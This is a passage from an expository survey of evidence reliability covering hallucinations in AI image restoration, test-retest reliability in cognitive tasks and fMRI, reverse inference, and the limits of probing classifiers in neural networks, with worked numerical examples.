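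*Nature Methods*, which had published CARE, ran two comments on the subject in 2021. One was Hoffman, Slavitt and Fitzpatrick's *The promise and peril of deep learning in microscopy*. The other, *Avoiding a replication crisis in deep-learning-based bioimage analysis*, raises concerns about inappropriate use and describes ways to validate results.

### Mapping hallucinations

Researchers can catch some false structures without knowing what the specimen looks like. They run the restored picture through a model of the instrument and compare the result with the actual data. If the two-pixel instrument reads 10 and a network returns (6, 6), the picture fails the check because its pixels add up to 12. But (5, 5) and (9, 1) both pass, so the check can't find errors in the null space.

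Bhadra and colleagues defined a separate map for each kind of error. The measurement-space map compares the restored image with what the data can stably determine, and can be computed without knowing the true object. The null-space map shows errors in the part of the image that the method had to fill in. Computing it requires knowing the true object, so it is useful for testing a method but can't be used to check a new patient's scan.

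They tried the null-space map on simulated magnetic resonance scans made from real brain images. The simulated scanner skipped two-thirds of its measurements, as a real one might to shorten a scan. They trained a network on 2,500 images of adult brains, then tested it on 69 more adult images and 69 from a dataset on epilepsy surgery in children. They compared the network with two methods that use no training images. One favours images with few abrupt changes, and the other, deep image prior, fits an untrained network to each scan.

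The scores below measure how closely the restored images matched the true images in the regions where each method's map showed the largest coherent errors. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Test images | Trained network | Few abrupt changes | Deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The trained network was clearly best on adults but lost nearly all of its advantage on the children. It also produced some distinct false structures in the children's images that the other methods didn't. Those images came from different scanners as well as different brains, so the study can't show which change caused the worse results.

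All three methods showed one false structure that wasn't a hallucination. It appeared because the simulated data contained an error that the methods didn't account for. Hallucinations don't always matter, since a false texture might have no effect on a diagnosis. Bhadra and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the map to keep only errors relevant to a stated task. Someone has to choose the filter, and *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) points out that a threshold that works for one restoration problem may not work for another. *CHEM* (2025) reports that researchers have no agreed framework for detecting and measuring hallucinations.

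### Better scores and worse detection

Researchers usually judge restored images by average pixel error or structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. In *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* (2021), Li, Zhou and colleagues tested whether denoising that improves these scores also makes a faint signal easier to detect. They simulated gamma camera images with a lumpy background and added a small bell-shaped spot to half of them, at a known place. Then they trained denoising networks with 3 to 13 layers.

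| Images | Typical pixel error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy originals | 75.4 | 0.37 |
| Denoised, 3 layers | 13.1 | 0.937 |
| Denoised, 13 layers | 11.5 | 0.954 |

By these measures, denoising greatly improved the images, and deeper networks improved them more. But all the main mathematical observers were worse at detecting the spot in the denoised images than in the noisy ones. For the observers that made the most use of how pixels vary together, including an approximation of the ideal observer, detection got worse as the denoising network got deeper.

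A simpler set of networks showed where the loss occurred. On the noisy images, a version of the Hotelling observer had an area under the ROC curve of 0.638, where 0.5 is guessing. After a 15-layer denoiser it had 0.616, which is a loss of about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. Its performance held steady through the first 14 layers and fell only at the last, which combined 32 intermediate images into one. The denoiser had added a null space of its own to the microscope's or scanner's. (Some of the information may have become very faint instead of disappearing, because this observer ignored the faintest patterns in the data.)

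The loss also depended on the size of the spot. Deeper denoising caused no significant loss for the widest spots but quickly reduced performance for the smallest. Li, Zhou and colleagues explain that the training counted every pixel equally, so a large spot influenced the network more than a small one. A laboratory could therefore find that a denoiser is harmless for large structures and wrongly assume the same for small ones.

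### When restoration helps

Processing can help people and ordinary programs, though it can't help an ideal observer. In the same study, a shallow network that was poor at detecting the spot did better after a shallow denoiser cleaned the images. The benefit disappeared when either the detecting network or the denoiser had more layers.

Stringer and Pachitariu (2025) give a stronger example in *Cellpose3*. They studied segmentation, which means outlining each cell so that a program can count or measure it. They added enough noise to test images to roughly halve the accuracy of their segmentation program. Denoising the images before segmentation raised the accuracy again. It also worked better than retraining the program on noisy images, although the retrained program could in principle have learned to do the denoising itself.

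When the denoiser was trained to match clean images pixel by pixel, it sometimes blurred or removed the boundaries between cells. These boundaries take up few pixels, but a segmentation program needs them to separate touching cells. Stringer and Pachitariu instead connected the denoiser to a fixed segmentation program and trained the denoiser to reduce that program's errors while keeping the images similar in appearance to clean ones. This improved cell segmentation. For nuclei, which have simpler shapes, all the training goals worked about equally well.

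Biologists also often have to choose between a restored image and no usable image. A flatworm that flinches in bright light can't be filmed clearly under it, and even a better detector still needs light. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* (2026) concludes that restoration has substantially eased the trade-off between light exposure and information, but hasn't removed it.

### Testing by biological question

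Restoration that improves segmentation in one set of images doesn't always improve it in new specimens. *Single cell resolution 3D imaging and segmentation within intact live tissues* (2025) reports that Cellpose3's restoration and a conventional deblurring program both made three-dimensional images of live tissue look better, but neither improved the segmentation, and deblurring broke the outlines into many fragments. This doesn't contradict the Cellpose3 results, which came from different images, most of them degraded on purpose. But it means a laboratory can't tell from appearance whether restoration will help it outline cells.

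Stringer and Pachitariu tested for hallucinated cells by counting how many cells their program found where there were none. The rate of these false detections was about the same in restored and noisy images. This is good evidence that restoration wasn't adding cells, but the test would not reveal a false structure inside a real cell.

Biologists who map gene activity count the RNA molecules in a tissue. Each molecule may be only a small spot in the image, and short exposures cause them to miss some. According to *Imaging-Based Spatial Transcriptomics* (2026), learned restoration partly recovered the detection rate of longer exposures in thick tissue. That could be enough to find which cells use a gene heavily, but the count of molecules per cell would still be too low.

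Restoration can also change brightness, which biologists use to estimate how much of a protein is present. Buhn, Adunur and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of deep learning approaches for extreme low-SNR image restoration*, tested five denoising methods on 15 sets of microscope images. Large images didn't fit in the computer's memory, so the researchers processed them in tiles, and neighbouring tiles came out with different brightness. A biologist could still count cells in such an image but might wrongly conclude that cells in one tile contained more protein. The researchers' solution was to adjust each tile to match its neighbours, which removes the visible seams but doesn't establish the correct brightness for any tile.

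*MicroDiffuse3D* (2026) tests a newer restoration model on both questions. It reports fewer wrongly merged cells and false detections than competing methods, and more accurate brightness along lines drawn through the tissue.

Rare structures are the hardest to test for, because they barely affect the usual scores. In Buhn and colleagues' comparison, a method called Restormer had the best peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) on every set of images, by at least 0.86 decibels. PSNR compares the average squared pixel error with the square of the maximum brightness:

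PSNR = 10 log₁₀(maximum² / average squared error).

A restored image of 512 by 512 pixels with a typical error of 5% of the maximum brightness has a PSNR of 26 decibels. If the network also erases a real spot covering 25 pixels, each half the maximum brightness above the background, the PSNR falls by only about 0.04 decibels. Erasing 20 such spots would lower it by about 0.75 decibels, still less than Restormer's smallest lead. Nothing suggests that Restormer erases spots, but its PSNR couldn't rule it out. Buhn and colleagues warn that tiny distortions can matter a great deal to a biologist while hardly changing these scores, and they call for measures designed for microscopy.

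Networks that add finer resolution need especially careful testing. Li, Zhu and colleagues describe their output as "a prediction at best", because the network can't retrieve detail absent from its input. In an example they cite, a network trained to turn ordinary confocal images into super-resolution ones failed to separate some protein filaments that a real super-resolution microscope showed clearly. It also put some nuclear pores, the openings in the membrane around the nucleus, in slightly different places. Such an image might be good enough to show that a nucleus has many pores but not to measure the distances between them.

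### Estimates of uncertainty

Some networks also estimate how wrong their output might be. Weigert and colleagues had CARE produce a range of likely values for each pixel rather than a single value. They also trained groups of about five networks on the same examples in different random orders and measured how much the networks' outputs differed. Large differences were a useful warning that part of an image was unreliable.

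As Weigert and colleagues acknowledge, agreement among the networks is much weaker evidence that an image is right, because all the networks could make the same mistake. Five networks trained on two-pixel pictures in which both pixels were equally bright would all return (5, 5), even when the true picture was (9, 1). Their outputs share a source of error, as do micrographs of several bacteria treated with the same fixative.

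Newer methods generate several possible images from the same data. *Diffusion-based deep learning method for augmenting ultrastructural imaging and volume electron microscopy* (2024) applies a diffusion model, which builds images by gradually removing random noise, to electron micrographs and calculates uncertainty values for the result. Seitz and Liu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Localization Microscopy by Variational Diffusion*, use a diffusion model to locate closely packed fluorescent molecules. Several arrangements of molecules could have produced the same blurred image, and the model generates a range of them.

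A set of possible images can be more useful than an error range for each pixel, because the size of the uncertainty depends on the question. Suppose a model trained equally on (9, 1) and (1, 9) generates each of them half the time when the reading is 10. Each pixel then has a standard deviation of 4. The total is 10 in every generated image, so its uncertainty is zero, but treating the two pixel errors as independent would give it a standard deviation of √2 × 4, or about 5.7. The left side is brighter in half of the images, which correctly shows that the data don't determine which side is brighter.

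These estimates still depend on the training examples. A diffusion model trained only on even pictures would generate (5, 5) every time, and its outputs would show no uncertainty about which side was brighter. To find out whether the estimates are right for a rare structure, a laboratory needs to test the model on specimens known to contain it. Belthangady and Royer also advise confirming any discovery with separate experiments.

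## Psychology and brain scanning: group effects, individual differences and mental states

Psychologists use the word "reliable" in two senses. An experimenter calls an effect reliable if it appears nearly every time someone repeats the study. A researcher who studies how people differ calls a test reliable if it ranks people in the same order each time they take it. The same test can be very reliable in one sense and unreliable in the other.

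In the Stroop task, people name the colour of letters. They take longer when the letters spell a different colour, such as "red" in blue letters. A large replication project found this effect in every attempt, so the task reliably shows that conflicting words slow people down on average. It is less reliable for identifying which people they slow down most.

### Strong effects and poor rankings

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave seven well-established tasks to three groups of students, 154 people in all, and tested them again about three weeks later. They measured how consistently each task ranked the students with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

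ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance).

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The variance between sessions covers changes that affect everyone, such as improvement with practice, and the error variance covers changes that differ from person to person. The ICC is therefore the share of the total variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. By common rules of thumb, an ICC of 0.6 is good and 0.8 is excellent.

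| Task | What the score measures | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Go/no-go | Key presses when people should have held back | 0.76 and 0.76 |
| Posner cueing | Time gained when an arrow correctly shows where a target will appear | 0.70 |
| Stroop | Time lost when a word names a different colour | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| Flanker | Time lost when surrounding arrows point the other way | 0.40 and 0.57 |
| Stop-signal | Time needed to cancel a response | 0.36 and 0.49 |
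| SNARC | Time gained when small numbers go with the left hand and large ones with the right | 0.22 |
| Navon | Time gained in recognising a large letter instead of the small letters that form it | 0 |

(Two groups of students did the tasks that have two figures.)

The contrast is clearest in the Navon task. The advantage for large letters was highly robust and about the same size in both sessions, but a student's score in the first session did not predict whether they would score above or below average in the second.

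The individual figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the flanker task's 0.40 runs from 0.12 to 0.61, and the figure for Posner cueing falls to 0.56 without one unusual participant. But a questionnaire about impulsive behaviour, designed to tell people apart, ranked these same students consistently, with ICCs between 0.70 and 0.91 across the groups.

Subtraction causes part of the problem. In the first group, reaction times on the flanker task had ICCs of 0.74 when the arrows agreed and 0.66 when they conflicted, but the difference between them had an ICC of only 0.40. Subtracting cancels whatever the two conditions share, as it did with the impact and extinction dates. Here it cancels each person's general speed, which varies a lot between people, and what remains varies much less. Skipping the subtraction would raise the ICC, but the score would mostly measure how fast people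 are rather than how well they handle conflict.

### Why a uniform effect helps one question and harms the other

Suppose a task slows people down by 50 ms on average. The true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 ms, and each person's measured effect has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 ms. If 50 people do the task, their measured effects have an expected standard deviation of √(10² + 20²), or about 22.4 ms.

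To test whether the average effect is real, a researcher calculates *t*, the average divided by its standard error. The standard error is 22.4/√50, or about 3.2 ms, so *t* is about 16. A value above about 2 usually counts as evidence of an effect. But if the group average doesn't change between sessions, the ICC is 10²/(10² + 20²), or 0.2. If two people were picked at random, the one with the larger measured effect would have the larger true effect only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

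The table shows what happens if people differ by more or less than this while everything else stays the same.

| True spread between people | *t* for the average effect | ICC | Chance of ordering two people correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 17.1 | 0.06 | 58% |
| 10 ms | 15.8 | 0.20 | 65% |
| 20 ms | 12.5 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 40 ms | 7.9 | 0.80 | 85% |

When everyone responds in nearly the same way, a sample of 50 gives a precise average, but people differ too little for the test to detect much difference between them. Hedge and colleagues suggest that this is why many classic tasks rank people poorly. Experimenters kept the tasks that gave clear average effects, and people tend to differ least on those tasks.

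In *Reliability and statistical power*, Krajcsi (2026) argues that this is not strictly a paradox. For a given average effect and number of people, *t* depends on the sum of the two variances, while the ICC depends on their ratio, so neither figure determines the other. If both the spread and the error in the example were half as large, *t* would double to about 32 and the ICC would still be 0.2. Krajcsi also points out that nobody knows whether tasks that produce robust effects usually rank people badly, because the studies that found this mostly used tasks scored by subtraction.

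Reducing the error helps with both questions. If it comes entirely from variation between trials, giving each person four times as many trials would halve it to 10 ms, raising *t* to 25 and the ICC to 0.5. Researchers can also redesign the task. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) reports measuring individuals reliably in under 100 trials, using a flanker task and a mixture of two other tasks, both altered to make people pay more attention to the conflicting information.

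A low ICC also makes correlations between measures harder to detect. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' ICCs. If the true correlation is 0.5 and both ICCs are 0.6, researchers can expect to observe a correlation of 0.3. Hedge and colleagues calculate that a study would then need 84 people instead of 29 to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

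Low reliability also weakens comparisons between patients and healthy people, although researchers often assume that a task with a strong "group effect" is safe for them. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) quotes several papers that make this mistake. The Stroop effect compares the same people under two conditions, so differences between people only make it harder to detect. But a comparison of patients with healthy controls looks for a difference between people. In the worked example, suppose that patients' true effects are 5 ms larger on average, or half the true spread. That is only 0.22 standard deviations of the observed effects, which have a spread of 22.4 ms. By Karvelis and Diaconescu's formula, a study would need about 630 people to detect the difference, instead of about 125 if there were no measurement error.

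### The same problem in brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve cell activity. Researchers typically subtract the signal during one task, such as looking at shapes, from the signal during another, such as looking at emotional faces. They developed many of these tasks to find out how brains respond on average, and later used them to look for signs of mental illness in individuals.

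*What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) combined 90 experiments that had scanned people more than once. The average ICC was 0.397 in the 77 experiments that reported every ICC they had calculated, and 0.705 in the 13 that reported only the values above some cut-off. Anyone who relied on the selective reports would have thought the measures much more reliable than they were.

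They also examined 11 common tasks in two newer sets of scans, from 45 and 20 people who were scanned twice, a few months apart. Every task strongly activated its target region in the group as a whole, but the ICCs for those regions ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. The scanners were not the cause, because ICCs for the average thickness of the brain's outer layer were about 0.95 in the same people.

Elliott and colleagues say that their average of 0.397 is close to a figure of 0.45 for the Stroop task. That figure is Hedge and colleagues' average for all their behavioural measures, and the Stroop effect was more reliable than that, but the comparison is fair for behavioural tasks in general. Ahmad Hariri, the Elliott paper's senior author, said that the findings were "more relevant to my work than just about anyone else's", according to IPS News.

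Philip Kragel and colleagues replied in *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure* (2021) that Elliott and colleagues had relied on small samples and an outdated measure, the average signal in one region. Measures that combine many voxels in a weighted pattern had reached ICCs above 0.75 in larger studies. Kragel's team also argued that for some uses of fMRI, a scan only has to show whether a mental state or event is present, and found that scans from the group of 45 showed this very well across about four months.

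The point about weighted patterns is a valid reply to Elliott and colleagues, whose results came from single regions. The point about mental states concerns a different question. A scan may consistently show whether someone is looking at faces or shapes, but a psychiatrist who wants to know whose response to faces is unusually strong still needs a measure that ranks people.

One of the patterns Kragel and colleagues had in mind is the Neurologic Pain Signature, a set of weights trained to predict how much pain people report from heat. Han, Ashar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*, tested it on 295 people from eight studies. With about 70 trials per person, its ICC within a day was 0.84. Its effect size was 1.45 for tracking the rise and fall of one person's pain, but only 0.49 for predicting which people reported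 more pain than others. By the usual standard, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

A high ICC therefore does not make the signature a substitute for people's own reports of pain, and Han and colleagues warn against using it as one. The signature ranks people consistently, but largely on something other than the pain they report. It would also be a poor way to find out whether a placebo had made people feel better, because in a meta-analysis that Han and colleagues cite, placebos moderately reduced reported pain but hardly changed the signature.

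### Noise, change and stable differences

Later work has shown that a low ICC can have several causes. In *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences*, Freund, Chen and colleagues (2025) scanned 27 people doing the Stroop task in six sessions each, with more than 200 trials per session. The usual method averages each person's trials before calculating the ICC, so leftover variation between trials lowers the result. They used a statistical model that estimates this variation separately. With this model, people's underlying responses in many regions towards the front and top of the brain were almost perfectly stable over several months.

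An ordinary short scan may still rank people poorly. In the worked example, the ICC of the measured scores was only 0.2, even though the true effects could be identical in both sessions and such a model might correctly find them perfectly stable. Freund and colleagues' result is good evidence that lasting differences exist, but a clinic would need enough data from each patient to detect them.

In other cases the brain's response does change. *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response* (2025) reports ICCs between about 0 and 0.15 for the response to rewards in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, even though the scans were close together. The two halves of a single run agreed acceptably well, so measurement error did not explain the low ICCs. The responses seemed to vary within each person, partly with mood and alertness. An accurate thermometer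 would also have a low ICC among people whose temperatures kept changing. A response that changes from day to day is unsuitable for predicting who will become ill years later, but it may be well suited to studying mood.

Mapping one person's brain is a different use of scanning. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* (2026) scanned two people at length and compared maps of the side of the frontal lobe made from separate halves of the data. For most tasks, 30 minutes of scanning per half was enough for the maps to agree closely. These maps show where each person's brain responds, but a sample of two is too small to test how well the strength of the response would rank people in a population.

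Group results are not always dependable either. *Evaluating the reliability of functional near-infrared spectroscopy data* (2026) describes a study that used light to measure blood oxygen while people solved reasoning problems. Individual results were inconsistent between sessions. The group's pattern of activity for reasoning compared with rest was fairly stable, correlating at 0.69 between sessions, but its pattern for harder compared with easier problems correlated at only 0.23.

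### From an active region to a mental state

Researchers have often inferred a person's mental state from activity in a brain region. For example, a study might find activity in a region that responds to fear and report that the participants were afraid. The psychologist Russell Poldrack examined this reasoning, called reverse inference, in an influential 2006 paper. Reverse inference is difficult because most regions respond in many mental states.

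Bayes' rule shows how much an active region reveals:

P(fear | active) = P(active | fear) × P(fear) / P(active).

Suppose a brain region is active in 80% of scans of frightened people and 40% of scans of other people, and that one scan in ten is of a frightened person. Of 1,000 scans, 100 are of frightened people, and the region is active in 80 of them. It is also active in 360 of the other 900. If the region is active in a scan, the chance that the person is frightened is therefore 80/440, or about 18%.

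The same scans are good evidence that fear activates the region, because it is active twice as often in frightened people as in others. To support the reverse inference, from activity to fear, the region would have to be rarely active in other states. If it were active in only 5% of the other scans, there would be 45 false alarms instead of 360, and the chance of fear when the region is active would rise to 80/125, or 64%.

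The answer also depends on which other mental states the person might be in. Suppose an experimenter knows that each person is either frightened or resting quietly, with equal probability, and that the region is active in 5% of scans of resting people. If the region is active, there is then a 94% chance that the person is frightened. The experimenter could rightly trust the scan to distinguish fear from rest, but could still be wrong to use it to detect fear outside the laboratory, where people may also be angry, surprised or concentrating hard.

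Weighted patterns can make reverse inference safer if researchers test them against states that might be mistaken for the one they are studying. According to Han and colleagues, earlier studies found that the pain signature responded to painful heat, pressure, electric shocks and stimulation of internal organs, but not to harmless warmth, signs of a coming threat, reminders of social rejection, unpleasant pictures or the sight of someone else in pain. These findings rule out several important alternatives. The signature may respond somewhat to certain tasks involving touch or movement, so a study in which people move would need further checks.

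### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They tested 8,064 voxels for a difference between the photographs and rest, using a threshold that a voxel with no real response would pass once in 1,000 times. Sixteen voxels passed, some of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain.

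With 8,064 tests at that threshold, chance alone would produce about eight false positives on average. If the voxels were independent, the chance of at least one would be more than 99.9%. Noise in neighbouring voxels tends to rise and fall together, so false positives often come in clumps, and a count of sixteen is not surprising. A simple correction divides the acceptable overall risk by the number of tests, so to keep the risk of any false positive below 5%, each voxel would have to pass a threshold of about one in 160,000. When Bennett and colleagues applied standard corrections, no active voxels remained.

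The original threshold would have been strict enough for testing a single voxel chosen in advance, since the risk of a false positive would have been one in 1,000. But it was nearly useless for finding out whether any voxel in the whole scan was active.

The error in the salmon study differs from the error in reverse inference, although people sometimes cite the salmon as a reason to distrust all claims about the mind based on brain scans. The salmon's voxels had not responded to anything. In the fear example, the region really was active in all 440 scans, and the mistake would be to conclude that the person must be frightened. A stricter threshold removes false activity, but that region would still respond to many states besides fear. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which applies the example to research on neural networks, likewise separates errors of estimation from claims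 about something other than what the researchers measured.

### Receptive fields

Evidence can also fail to match a claim because researchers collected it under the wrong conditions. A cell in the visual system responds to light in a limited part of the scene, called its receptive field. To map these fields, physiologists used to anaesthetise an animal, show it isolated spots or bars of light, and record when the cell fired. They took the results as the cell's characteristic response.

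*Forging Model/World relations* (Peschard, 2012) describes how researchers later found that a cell's response also depends on factors missing from those experiments. Some researchers use photographs and other images as stimuli to study how the complexity of the scene affects the cell. Others stress that animals look around and explore, and have used a mobile robot with a camera to study this in a real environment. Researchers still disagree about which of these factors a full account of the receptive field has to cover.

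The older recordings remain reliable for what physiologists now call the "classical" receptive field, which is how a cell responds to simple lights while the animal is passive, but not for how the cell responds in natural scenes. The early experimenters left the rest of the scene dark, so a cell might respond to a bar of light exactly as the recordings show and still respond differently when the same bar is the edge of a leaf among other leaves.

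## Probes in neural networks: information present and information used

Researchers can record every number that an artificial neural network calculates, whereas physiologists cannot record all the activity in an animal's visual system. Even with a complete recording, it is often unclear what the numbers mean.

A language model, for example, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer turns each token into a new list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long. These lists are the network's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off this activity, such as whether a word is a noun. Making one takes four steps:

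1. Researchers label a set of examples with the property.
2. They run the examples through the network, which they leave unchanged, and record the activity at one layer.
3. They train the probe to predict the labels from the recordings. A linear probe, the simplest kind, uses a weighted sum of the numbers, like the Hotelling observer.
4. They score the probe on new examples, by its accuracy or by the area under its ROC curve.

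People have used a high score to answer four different questions:

- Is the property readable from the activity?
- Did training put it there?
- Does the network use it?
- Will the probe detect it in new situations?

A toy network shows that a network can contain information it doesn't use. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each either +1 or −1. Its internal activity is the pair (*a*, *b*), and its output is 1 × *a* + 0 × *b*, which equals *a*. A probe with weights of 0 and 1 reads *b* perfectly from the activity, but erasing *b* by setting the second number to zero leaves the output the same for every input.

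Training also may not be what made *b* readable. Suppose the network's random initial weights turned the inputs into the pair (2*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*). Subtracting twice the second number from the first and dividing by three gives *b*, so a linear probe could have read it perfectly before training.

If *a* and *b* were equal in every example used to train the probe, it could get a perfect score by reading *a* instead of *b*. Testing it on more examples of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, but once *a* and *b* varied independently, it would be right about *b* only half the time.

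### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identified parts of speech from the activity of ELMo, a language model. For comparison, they gave each word a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

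| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned meaningless labels nearly as well. Its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents them. However, simple probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form. Small neural networks were more accurate than the simplest probe at linking each word to the one it grammatically depends on.

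*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control tasks assume the network's activity can't contain the information needed for the random tags. But the activity usually reveals which word the network is processing, which is the information a probe needs to look up a memorised tag. A high control score shows that the probe can memorise tags, but not that it memorised anything in the real task.

Researchers still use these controls. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that of 591 probes that fitted their training examples well, 426 failed almost completely on new ones, so they had only memorised the training examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut. Its probes predicted whether transplanting a language model's internal state from one point in its written reasoning would succeed. Transplants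 from earlier points succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by using position alone. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 original probes beat the shuffled versions, by an average of more than 0.26 in area under the ROC curve, so they were using more than position.

### What training adds

Researchers test whether training made a property readable by running the same probe on a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's representations of individual words but left the layers that add context untrained. A linear probe still identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two trained layers. For grammatical links between words, accuracy was 79.9% on the untrained version and 89.7% and 84.5% on the trained layers. Training the context layers therefore improved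 the probe's accuracy much more for grammatical links than for parts of speech.

The difference in probe scores between trained and untrained networks can be even smaller. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes probes on a network that designs molecules. The probes scored 0.586 for drug-likeness on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy, and scores for the other chemical properties differed by at most 0.036. Someone who saw only the trained network's scores might have concluded that it had learned chemistry. It had learned something, because it could design good molecules and the untrained copy couldn't, but these probes didn't detect what had changed.

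Random networks can do this because mixing numbers together often preserves the information in them, as in the toy network. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes for comparisons between numbers scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on an untrained language model. The study suggests that the probes learned a value for each number from its token, so it doesn't treat these scores as evidence that the model represents the comparison.

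Testing a probe on an untrained network can also support the probe's result. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies networks that follow a chain of links one step at a time. On an untrained network, probes for the intermediate steps stayed within 0.008 of chance, so whatever they detected in the trained network came from training.

### Information the network does not use

Even when information survives training, the network may not use it for the task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentences whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. In one type of network, a probe then identified the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% after training on ordinary sentences. Guessing would have been right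 50% of the time.

Much of this information came from the ready-made word descriptions that the networks started with. With random starting descriptions, the two figures fell to about 63% and 64%, which was still above chance and still about the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

Ravichander and colleagues also made an artificial task in which a network classified pairs of strings by whether they began with the same letter. They inserted an irrelevant letter "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes still identified the strings containing it much more often than chance, especially in larger networks, which have more room for information the task doesn't require.

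Erasure tests the network's use of information more directly. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) examined BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction it relied on (a weighted combination of the network's internal numbers), trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing. Then they checked how well BERT could still predict words. Because deleting any direction might harm prediction, they compared the results with those from deleting the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

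| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after erasing it | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe identified the starts of phrases accurately, but erasing that information from BERT's representations did not harm the model's performance. Erasing information about part of speech harmed it a great deal. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because erasing them meant removing 738 of the representations' 768 directions, and removing that many at random was almost as damaging.

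The finding about phrases is also limited to one stage of BERT and one way of running it. Elazar and colleagues erased the information just before the final prediction, and BERT may have used it earlier. The input also included the word BERT was predicting, which explains the 94% accuracy. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before any erasure. Erasing phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 percentage points, while erasing part of speech lowered it by about 24 points.

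Many later researchers deleted only the single direction that their probe had found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains why this can mislead. Suppose a network stores a value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can still read *y*. If the next layer reads the first copy, the network fails even though *y* is still there. If it reads the second, nothing changes, however much the network depends on *y*. So neither result shows whether the network needs the information. (Deleting one number was enough in the toy network only because it stored *b* once.)

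Jiang trained networks on tasks such as counting how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. Full erasure then showed that some information that had seemed unimportant was essential. Erasing it reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while deleting as many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Full erasure removes only what a linear probe can read, so a network could still be using information stored in another form.

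### Partly used information

A probe may also pick up both information the network uses and information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2, a Google language model, when prompts told the model to answer factual questions falsely. They split the model's activity into simpler features with a sparse autoencoder (explained in the next section). Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's answer.

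Deleting features that appeared in both rankings changed up to 27% of the answers. Deleting the same number of features that were important only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. When the group chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the contrast was smaller, and the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%. Features that were important mainly for the probe therefore still had some effect on the model's answers.

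The gap between the information present in a model and the information it uses also differs between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could read relations between broader and narrower concepts in all four models tested. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, changing the directions the probes found often had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

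### Predicting behaviour without finding its cause

Sometimes researchers only want to predict what a network will do, so they don't need to know what information it uses. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. The networks could classify every training example correctly by checking either that a string had as many opening brackets as closing ones or that the brackets were properly nested. The two rules give different answers for strings such as ")(", which the group saved for testing.

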